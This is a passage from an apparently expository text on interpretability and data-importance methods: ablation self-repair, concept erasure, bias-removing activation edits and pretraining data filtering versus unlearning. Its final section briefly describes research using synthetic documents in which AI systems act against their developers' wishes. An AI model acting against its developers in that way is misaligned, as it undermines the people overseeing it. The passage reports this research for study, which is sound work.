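Ablating a component changes the input of every later component that reads its output. Some later components then push harder towards the model's original answer, or less hard against it, which undoes part of the damage. Researchers call this self-repair. A small change in the output after an ablation therefore does not show that the component was unused.

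### Direct and total effects

A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Since components add their outputs to the residual stream, the logit of the correct token is roughly a sum of their separate contributions. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish two effects of replacing a component's output:

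direct effect = change in the logit if all other components keep their original outputs

total effect = change in the logit if later components respond to the replacement

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, the direct effect of ablating it is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the total effect is −0.2 and self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

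The same 0.3 can arise in two ways. In the table, a later component either starts to help or stops opposing the head.

| Contribution to the logit | Backup: normal | Backup: head ablated | Opposition: normal | Opposition: head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Later component | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

When the later component acts as a backup, 60% of the original support for the token remains after the ablation. When it opposes the head, none of that support remains, and the logit falls by only 0.2 because the later component was already cancelling most of what the head wrote. The total effect is the same in both cases, so the ablation alone is not enough to distinguish them.

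### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the original study of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, found name mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and negative name movers, which lower its logit. When the researchers disabled the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues found that removing the three name movers reduced the model's margin for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

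The researchers who discovered the backups suspected that dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing activations, had caused them. But McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing its activations with those from other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

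"The Hydra Effect" found that when an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often compensated. It also found that late MLPs often lowered the logit of the model's preferred token, and lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that token was ablated. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair.

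Rushing and Nanda extended the work to individual heads and ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. Heads in the later layers of many models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after an ablation that should have lowered it.

Part of the repair required no response from any attention head or MLP. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number, S′, amplifies everything that remains:

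total effect = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by only 0.21, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to a small number of MLP neurons that normally counteract the ablated head. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The responsive neurons differed between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive for more than 16% of tokens. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

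### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already respond to a signal during normal operation, and that an ablation reveals this response by weakening the signal. A single ablation cannot test this idea, because one replacement value does not distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change in the signal.

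Researchers asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the model's answer.

Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, and let m be the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner. Replacing a with a value v gives a dose of

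λ = (v − m)/(a − m)

A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal about which of the two statements the model is reading, and −1 is the partner's signal. Suppose the activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that m is 3:

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Mean over a reference set | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Resampled from a similar true statement | about 5 | about 1 |
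| Resampled from a similar false statement | about 1 | about −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 |

Here zero ablation reverses the signal instead of removing it, and resampling may leave it almost unchanged. The dose also varies between statements. For a pair with activations of 3.1 and 2.9, mean ablation with the same mean of 3.2 gives a dose of 2, and zero ablation gives a dose of −30. In the real data, mean ablation produced doses as far as 5.1 from zero.

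Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a series of doses and measured the contribution of single neurons and other directions in later layers. A direction's contribution is the amount by which the margin for the right verdict falls when the direction takes the value it has on the partner statement, with the partner's core shifted by the same dose. Between doses of −1 and 1, the results approximately followed an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero:

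contribution = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is its fixed response to the core. A direction is a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it supports the verdict more, or opposes it less, as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

One neuron in Qwen, for example, has a constant of about −1.8 and a γ of about −1.2. By the fitted line, it contributes −3.0 normally and −1.8 at a dose of 0. It opposes the right verdict in both cases, but someone who saw only the difference would record 1.2 logits of compensation.

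Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65–91% of the variance at two other doses, depending on the model. Directions whose input weights aligned closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, but the alignment did not predict the slope's sign.

They then repeated the test on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that earlier researchers had labelled backups. The steepest slope was −0.89, for a copy-suppression head, which lowers the logit of the token the model is about to predict, and the next steepest was −0.13.

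### Whether the opposition was there before

These results support the claim that much of the apparent repair comes from relationships that exist before the ablation. For the backup heads, though, "opposition" refers to a negative slope, which means that a head would contribute more if the name movers' signal were weaker. Its overall contribution can still be positive, as the backups' direct contribution was in Gong and colleagues' measurements.

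The count of 68 shows that those directions respond to the core, but not that their responses are exactly linear. A curve through the same three doses predicted the responses at the other two with about a sixth of the line's weighted squared error, though allowing for curvature barely changed the slopes. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off and the law no longer fitted.

The main experiments covered one task and one answer token, and the researchers selected directions whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsehood. They acknowledge that other components might do nothing until an ablation activates them. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, but they swapped activations instead of deleting them, and they accept that LayerNorm matters more when activations are deleted. Self-repair under ordinary ablation therefore still seems to have more than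 one cause.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* that existing opposition affects how a model responds to an ablation. On the indirect-object task, they ablated enough name-copying heads in each of six Pythia models to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the correct name. The margin for that name rose by 0.05 in the 410-million-parameter model and fell by 0.38 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

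The smaller model's copy-suppression heads normally subtract an amount equal to about 25% of the margin, compared with 5% in the larger model, so the smaller model could recover more of the margin when the ablation weakened this suppression. Its other heads also offset more of the remaining loss. So the same direct damage can have very different total effects in two models, even when both perform the task almost perfectly.

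### Fixed weights and new weights

The weights stay the same during self-repair, so the model can respond only through existing connections. The copied-column model f = x1 has no connection to x2, so ablating x1 produces no repair, whereas retraining without X1 undoes the damage completely.

Self-repair can also occur when the data is not redundant. In the opposition example, the later component's output depends entirely on the head, so the head can show 60% self-repair even if no other feature contains its information. A model retrained without that information would have no substitute for it. Neither the presence nor the absence of self-repair is therefore evidence of whether the data is redundant.

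In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), researchers removed neurons that represented location names from DistilBERT, a small language model, and then trained it further. Neurons elsewhere in the network came to represent location names. An ablation with fixed weights could not have predicted this, because the training changed what those neurons did.

### When to ablate components together

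The effects of ablating components one at a time often do not sum to the effect of ablating them together. If two heads are redundant, removing both does more damage than the sum of the separate effects. If both are necessary, removing both does only half as much damage as that sum.

Real models show both patterns. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. *Accordion* (2026) examines a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of three adjacent layers together did only 15–33% as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, perhaps because each of these layers relies on the one before it. For layers spaced further apart, the figure was 96–103%.

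Researchers should ablate components jointly when their claim is about a group, for example that a model can do without all of them. Joint ablation also makes sense when several components carry the same signal. In Mistral, changing both core neurons at low doses produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to changing each alone, because either neuron keeps supplying the signal while the other is altered. When a component has a large direct effect but a small total effect, it is worth checking whether other components carry the same signal.

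Testing every combination is rarely practical. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three. Gong and colleagues start instead from a known set of heads and look for whatever becomes important without it:

score of head u = (size of u's effect after removing the set) − (size of u's effect in the intact model)

A head scores zero if it matters equally in both conditions or in neither. The second measurement is essential because a completely dormant backup can provably look identical to an irrelevant component in any test of single components in the intact model. The score identified the known backups in GPT-2 with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

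Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage, but the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the response depended on which heads were missing and not just on the amount of disruption. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model. The evidence is weaker beyond the known backups, where the score's average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12 across 12 tests involving four mechanisms.

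A researcher can measure what a component contributes during normal operation by holding the responding heads at their normal outputs instead of removing them. Gupta and colleagues did this for copy-suppression heads and the most responsive backups. The table gives average losses in logits, and a negative loss means the margin for the correct name increased.

| Model | Direct loss | Loss when later heads respond | Loss with responding heads held |
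|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, an ordinary ablation would make the name-copying heads look useless or slightly harmful, although they provided 0.80 logits of direct support. In the two larger models, the loss when the responding heads are held at their normal activations is larger than the direct loss, so holding them does not simply recover the direct effect. Other components still react, and the network may never produce this combination of altered and normal activations on its own.

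## Erasing a concept from a model's representations

A concept such as a word's part of speech may have no attention head or neuron of its own, so researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from a model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the concept, but the model's later layers may never use it. To test whether they do, researchers erase the concept from the activations and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

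### What a probe shows

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs a fixed model on labelled inputs, records each activation h, and finds weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b predicts the label. Suppose a hidden layer passes on two independent features, x1 and x2, and the model outputs only x1. A probe can predict x2 perfectly, even though changing x2 never changes the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that in real models, such unused information may be left over from earlier processing.

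A probe can also learn part of the task by itself, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained a small neural network to read parts of speech from GPT-2. This probe was right 94% of the time, but it reached 48% even after they reset GPT-2's weights to random values. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 13%.

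### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a test of whether a model uses what a probe can read. They applied it to BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, in five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property from the activations at one layer.
2. Remove the directions that the probe reads from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its directions too, until a new probe does hardly better than guessing the most common label.
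4. Run the rest of the model with its weights fixed and measure how often it predicts the right word.
5. Repeat step 4 after removing the same number of random directions instead.

The random comparison is necessary because BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing hundreds of them would damage almost any model. The table gives results for activations after the last layer, when the input included the word BERT had to predict. BERT's accuracy before any dimensions were removed was 94%.

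| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Guessing the commonest label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
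| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe could detect where phrases start and end, but erasing this information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much erasure hurt word prediction.

The result applies only to the step that turns the final activations into words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words and erased the boundaries from middle layers, predictions got somewhat worse.

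*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a similar separation in Pythia-70M, a small language model that had memorized certain texts. Removing the direction that a memorization probe read cut the probe's signal at that layer from 0.643 to 0.161. The model still recited the texts, and the probability it gave to each correct token fell by an average of at most about 11%.

### Three ways to erase a concept

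Removing a direction u of length 1 from an activation means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the eraser in the original experiments, takes its directions from the weights of trained probes. If Wᵢ is the weight matrix of the probe in round i, then after k rounds

h′ = Pₖ … P₂P₁h, where Pᵢ = I − Wᵢ⁺Wᵢ

Here, I is the identity matrix and Wᵢ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Wᵢ. Multiplying a representation by Pᵢ removes everything in it that probe i uses.

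Mean projection needs no probe. For each class i it computes

wᵢ = (average activation in class i) − (average activation in all other classes)

and removes all these directions at once. For nouns, the direction runs from the average of all other words to the average noun.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a third eraser, least-squares concept erasure:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

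where μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. When the concept has only two classes, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Mean projection also moves each activation along δ, but LEACE uses the correlations between directions to decide how far. It makes the smallest average squared change of any linear edit that gives both classes the same average.

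### What "no linear probe can recover it" means

Belrose and colleagues prove that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear probe's average loss on a class is never lower than its loss on that class's average activation. When these averages are all equal, the activations therefore give the probe no advantage. The proof covers every convex loss, including squared error and cross-entropy.

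The guarantee covers only averages. Suppose an activation h is −1 or 1 with equal probability in class A and always 0 in class B. Its average is 0 in both classes, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns to ignore it. But the absolute value of h identifies the class perfectly, and a later layer can compute it as max(0, h) + max(0, −h).

The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to fit the eraser, and it applies only to the population as a whole. A linear probe may still recover the concept within a subgroup, such as people in the same profession.

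### Repeating the experiment with more precise erasers

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, June 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three erasers. The table shows BERT's word accuracy, which was again 94% before any removal.

| Eraser and what it removed | Syntactic relation (%) | Fine part of speech (%) | Coarse part of speech (%) |
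|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, the property | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| INLP, random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection, the property | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Mean projection, random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE, the property | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| LEACE, random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property with INLP, so the INLP results no longer showed that BERT used those properties. INLP depends on random starting values, and this time it needed 765 projections to remove fine part of speech, compared with 585 in the original study. Mean projection and LEACE needed only 45, and removing that many random directions did almost no damage.

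The more precise erasers support the claim that BERT uses all three properties, but they give much smaller estimates of the effect. Erasing syntactic relations lowered accuracy by 85 percentage points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. The last two figures differ by a factor of two, so the true size of the effect remains uncertain.

The damage also became more specific. Erasing coarse part of speech with mean projection or LEACE reduced accuracy on determiners, such as "the", by 68 points, without affecting verbs. INLP also reduced accuracy on verbs, by 10 points. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for phrase boundaries, so they did not retest that result.

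The choice of eraser can change where a model seems to use a concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

They also erased part of speech from every layer of several larger language models. LLaMA-7B's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older eraser that ignores correlations between directions. Even LEACE probably does some unrelated damage. It raised Pythia-12B's loss to 3.20, but a model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do no worse than 2.66, the loss from guessing based on token frequencies alone.

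### Erasing too much

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls an eraser complete if it removes all of the target concept and selective if it leaves everything else unchanged. Either criterion is easy to meet alone, because an eraser that does nothing is perfectly selective and one that deletes the whole activation is perfectly complete.

Poor selectivity can make a model appear to use a concept that it ignores. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe may rely partly on correlated features even when the concept's own features would give it perfect accuracy. This happens if the correlated features help separate the hardest cases.

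Suppose an activation has one number for profession and one for gender, and a fair classifier predicts profession from the sign of the profession number alone. Because the two numbers are correlated in the data, a gender probe learns the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction changes (0.5, 1) to (−0.16, 0.12) and (0.5, −1) to (0.8, −0.6). The classifier now makes different predictions for two people who had the same profession score. It has become less accurate and less fair, and someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using gender.

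Mean projection and LEACE don't solve this problem, because their guarantee requires them to alter anything that is linearly correlated with the concept. Let x1 and x2 have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the outcome be x1 plus independent noise. The model f = x1 doesn't use x2, so its reliance on x2 is 0. Erasing x2 with LEACE, which also works for continuous quantities, replaces x1 with x1 − ρx2. The expected squared error then rises by ρ², which is 0.81 when ρ is 0.9. LEACE has to change x1 because a linear probe could otherwise use it to predict x2, and no eraser could meet the guarantee with a smaller average change to the output. As with observational Shapley values, the concept gets credit for information that it shares with other features.

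He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested concept erasure on chest X-rays in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. When the researchers used LEACE to erase tubes from an image model's activations, a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. It fell only to 0.865 when they used a version that removes just the differences between images with and without tubes that share the same diagnosis. Most of the original loss therefore came from erasing the link between tubes and the diagnosis.

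### Erasing too little

An incomplete eraser has the opposite effect, because the model can still use whatever remains. He and colleagues applied LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes. On new images, linear probes for the erased attribute had an average AUROC of 0.54–0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86–0.90.

Later layers can also turn these nonlinear traces back into a linear signal. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes erasing information about an image's background from layer 9 of DINOv2, an image model. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes could read the background again within two layers. The experiment allowed the model's weights to change, so training may have helped restore the signal. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study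 of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a measure of a galaxy's spatial extent became almost fully readable again after one attention step.

Elazar and colleagues found that BERT's later layers can recover a concept erased from an earlier one. After they erased coarse part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Erasing the concept at every layer limits this recovery but disturbs the model more. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can remove every nonlinear trace of a concept without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data is generated.

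The two errors work in opposite directions, so the damage after linear erasure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how much the model uses the concept.

### A fresh probe asks a different question

Researchers usually check an erasure by training a new probe on the altered activations. Because the probe's weights are fitted to those activations, its accuracy shows what information a newly trained probe can still extract. This test applies the data-importance question to activations. The model's own later layers have fixed weights and may respond quite differently.

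If the copied columns are activations, replacing x1 with its mean removes everything the model f = x1 uses, but a fresh probe can still read x2. The two tests can give different results even when an edit deletes nothing. Halving x1 halves the model's output, for example, but a fresh probe can compensate by doubling its weight. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows that a new linear probe can in principle compensate for any such reversible edit, so its accuracy does not show how the edit affects the model's behaviour.

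Belrose and colleagues showed the practical difference with a classifier that predicts people's professions from BERT's activations on short biographies. For each profession, they measured the gap between the shares of women and men whose profession the classifier predicted correctly, then averaged the gaps.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasing gender | 79.3% | 0.198 |
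| After erasing gender, same classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasing gender, refitted classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting brought back about two thirds of the gap that erasure had removed, although no linear probe could recover gender from the fitting data as a whole. The proof by He and colleagues helps explain this. If gender and profession are correlated, activations that still predict profession linearly cannot have equal averages for women and men both overall and within every profession. The middle row applies to a company that keeps its classifier fixed, and the last row to one that shares the activations for others to train on.

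### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applies a related method to language models that screen job applicants. Karvonen and Marks gave models real IT résumés, changing only the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

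In simple prompts, these instructions kept the differences in interview rates close to zero. Then the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences of up to 12% appeared in both commercial and open models, always in favour of Black and female applicants. Adding details about Meta raised the gap between Black and white applicants in Mistral Small 24B from 2% to 11%.

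The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the implied race or gender changed, but neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. They found the directions using a separate set of artificial prompts, which also tested whether the directions would transfer to real résumés. For race and gender separately, they took four steps at each layer:

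1. Compute the average activation for each of the two groups.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. Move every activation to that midpoint: h′ = h − (h·u − b)u.

Setting the position along one direction to a midpoint resembles mean ablation restricted to that direction. Applying this edit at every token and layer while the model processed each résumé reduced the differences in interview rates to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all.

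The edit also worked when race was only implied. In résumés without names, the models favoured applicants affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. Editing the directions learned from explicit information about race greatly reduced this gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason for it, though a college can also signal other things, such as prestige.

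Since the models' weights stayed fixed and only the applicant's apparent identity changed, the experiment is good evidence that the decisions depended on activity along these directions. It does not show that the edit erased race and gender from the activations. Dividing by the spread in step 2 generally tilts u away from the difference between the group averages, so the edited groups can still have different averages, and a new linear probe could tell them apart. The researchers wanted to change the decisions and judged the edit by whether it did.

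The edit had little effect on general ability in two of the models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, but by 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. The replacement value mattered here too. In early tests, setting the position along these directions to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that the unusually large activations in Gemma-3 made those models more sensitive.

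## Training language models with the relevant documents removed

Concept erasure edits a model that has already learned the concept. Developers can also try to prevent the learning through data filtering, which means removing documents on a topic and training a model from scratch on the rest. Researchers mostly apply it to pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. To measure the effect, they compare the filtered model with one of the same design trained on the same number of tokens of unfiltered data.

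The comparison works like LOCO, with documents in place of columns. But LOCO withholds a column both during training and when the model is used, whereas a user can still supply the filtered information in a prompt.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters to test whether filtering the training data could keep them from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They measured this indirectly, using a public set of questions about related but harmless facts in subjects such as virology.

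Their filter had two stages. The first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to drop. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped everything flagged. Even with both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

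Each model trained on 550 billion tokens and then took two tests. The first was multiple choice with four options. The researchers had removed the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set. In the second test, the model saw each option separately, and its answer was the option it gave the highest probability after a correction for length.

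The unfiltered model scored 43% on the first test and 36% on the second. Four models trained with different combinations of the filters scored 34–37% on the first test and 24–27% on the second. Guessing would give 25%. The filtered models averaged between 55.5% and 57.9% on general benchmarks, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. They may have stayed above chance on the first test because comparing the options helps eliminate implausible ones.

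Small differences between a filtered model and its unfiltered twin are weak evidence about the effect of filtering. For example, one filtered model scored 54% on predicting the last word of a passage, a test unrelated to biology, while the unfiltered model scored 47%. There was only one model for each combination of filters, so the difference could be random variation or an effect of the text that replaced the deleted documents. The drop in biology scores is more convincing because it appeared in all four filtered models.

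O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well. The filtered models had not learned the facts in training, but they could still use them. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore give answers that it could not give from memory.

### Other sources of the same information

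The gap between the two models measures what the deleted documents add to the remaining data. As with the copied column, a small gap may mean only that the remaining data contains the same information.

Some of that information is in fragments of unrelated documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 learned some French from occasional French phrases in English web pages. They removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, dropping either whole documents or only the medical tokens within them. The largest model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When they removed tokens instead, the largest model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth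 of the computation.

The difference suggests that the document filter left a lot of medical information behind. Prediction loss may exaggerate the advantage of token filtering, because the method directly removes the model's training on predicting medical words. But token filtering also had a larger effect than document filtering on answers to common health questions. An AI judge rated the token-filtered models' answers about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

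Filters also miss whole documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. The model became much better at predicting Spanish when even a few Spanish stories slipped through. A stricter filter misses less but deletes more useful text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier from "Deep Ignorance" has to remove more harmless documents than hazardous ones to catch 98% of the hazardous ones.

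Removing every document that explicitly states a fact can still leave documents that together imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers gave code names to five cities, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, which gave only its distance and direction from known cities at least 2,000 km away. No statement identified the city, but distances from several known places are enough to locate it. The model then correctly answered which country City 50337 was in and what people eat there more often than a baseline that controlled for lucky guesses.

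Such inferences were unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task used to compare them, so implied facts may become a bigger problem as models improve. In contrast, Rathi and Radford found that filtering was more effective in larger models, but their largest model was small, and they measured general medical knowledge rather than the ability to reconstruct a particular missing fact.

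*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that on TOFU, a benchmark for removing facts from models, a model trained without the target facts still included them in a considerable share of its answers, possibly because the remaining examples were similar. A large gap between models trained with and without the relevant documents is therefore good evidence that those documents contributed something the remaining data did not, but a small gap does not show that the filtered model lacks information about the topic or that the deleted documents contained nothing useful.

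### Filtering compared with unlearning

Retraining a large model is expensive, so developers often try unlearning, which edits a trained model to suppress a topic. A common method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on that topic towards a random vector while trying to preserve its activations on other text. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found that the suppressed knowledge often remains in the weights. A low test score after unlearning therefore does not show how the model would perform if it had never seen the documents.

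One way to compare the methods is to measure how much further training on the topic a model needs to match a model trained on the unfiltered data. Shilov and colleagues measured this in 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. After RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology text. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without the medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well needed 92 million. By this measure, the articles on neighbouring subjects had added only a little to the model's performance on biology.

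In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document removal with a method that suppresses a topic during pretraining. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters, with losses relative to an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

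| Method | Change in loss, general text | Change in loss, medical questions | Medical text needed to match the twin (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +1.27 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +3.04 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +4.69 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +4.09 | 2.09 |

RMU removed the most knowledge, judged by the medical questions alone, but it hardly slowed relearning. Suppression during pretraining made relearning take about 20 times as much text, though only three times as much in the smallest models, which had 113 million parameters. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model once, and they point out that even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

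Suppression is a poor way to measure data importance, though it may be useful for safety. The suppressed model was trained against medical documents, so it does worse on medical questions than a model that was never trained on them. Its loss rose by 4.09, compared with 1.27 for document filtering, and the extra loss reflects the suppression as well as the missing information.

### Pretraining on text about AI

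O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in few documents. They expect it to work less well for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which do not depend on precise knowledge. A tendency to act against developers' wishes would also be a general one, and pretraining data contains many stories and articles about AI systems that act this way.

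In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary data. For another, they removed general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters, about 9% of the pretraining data. The last two received the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

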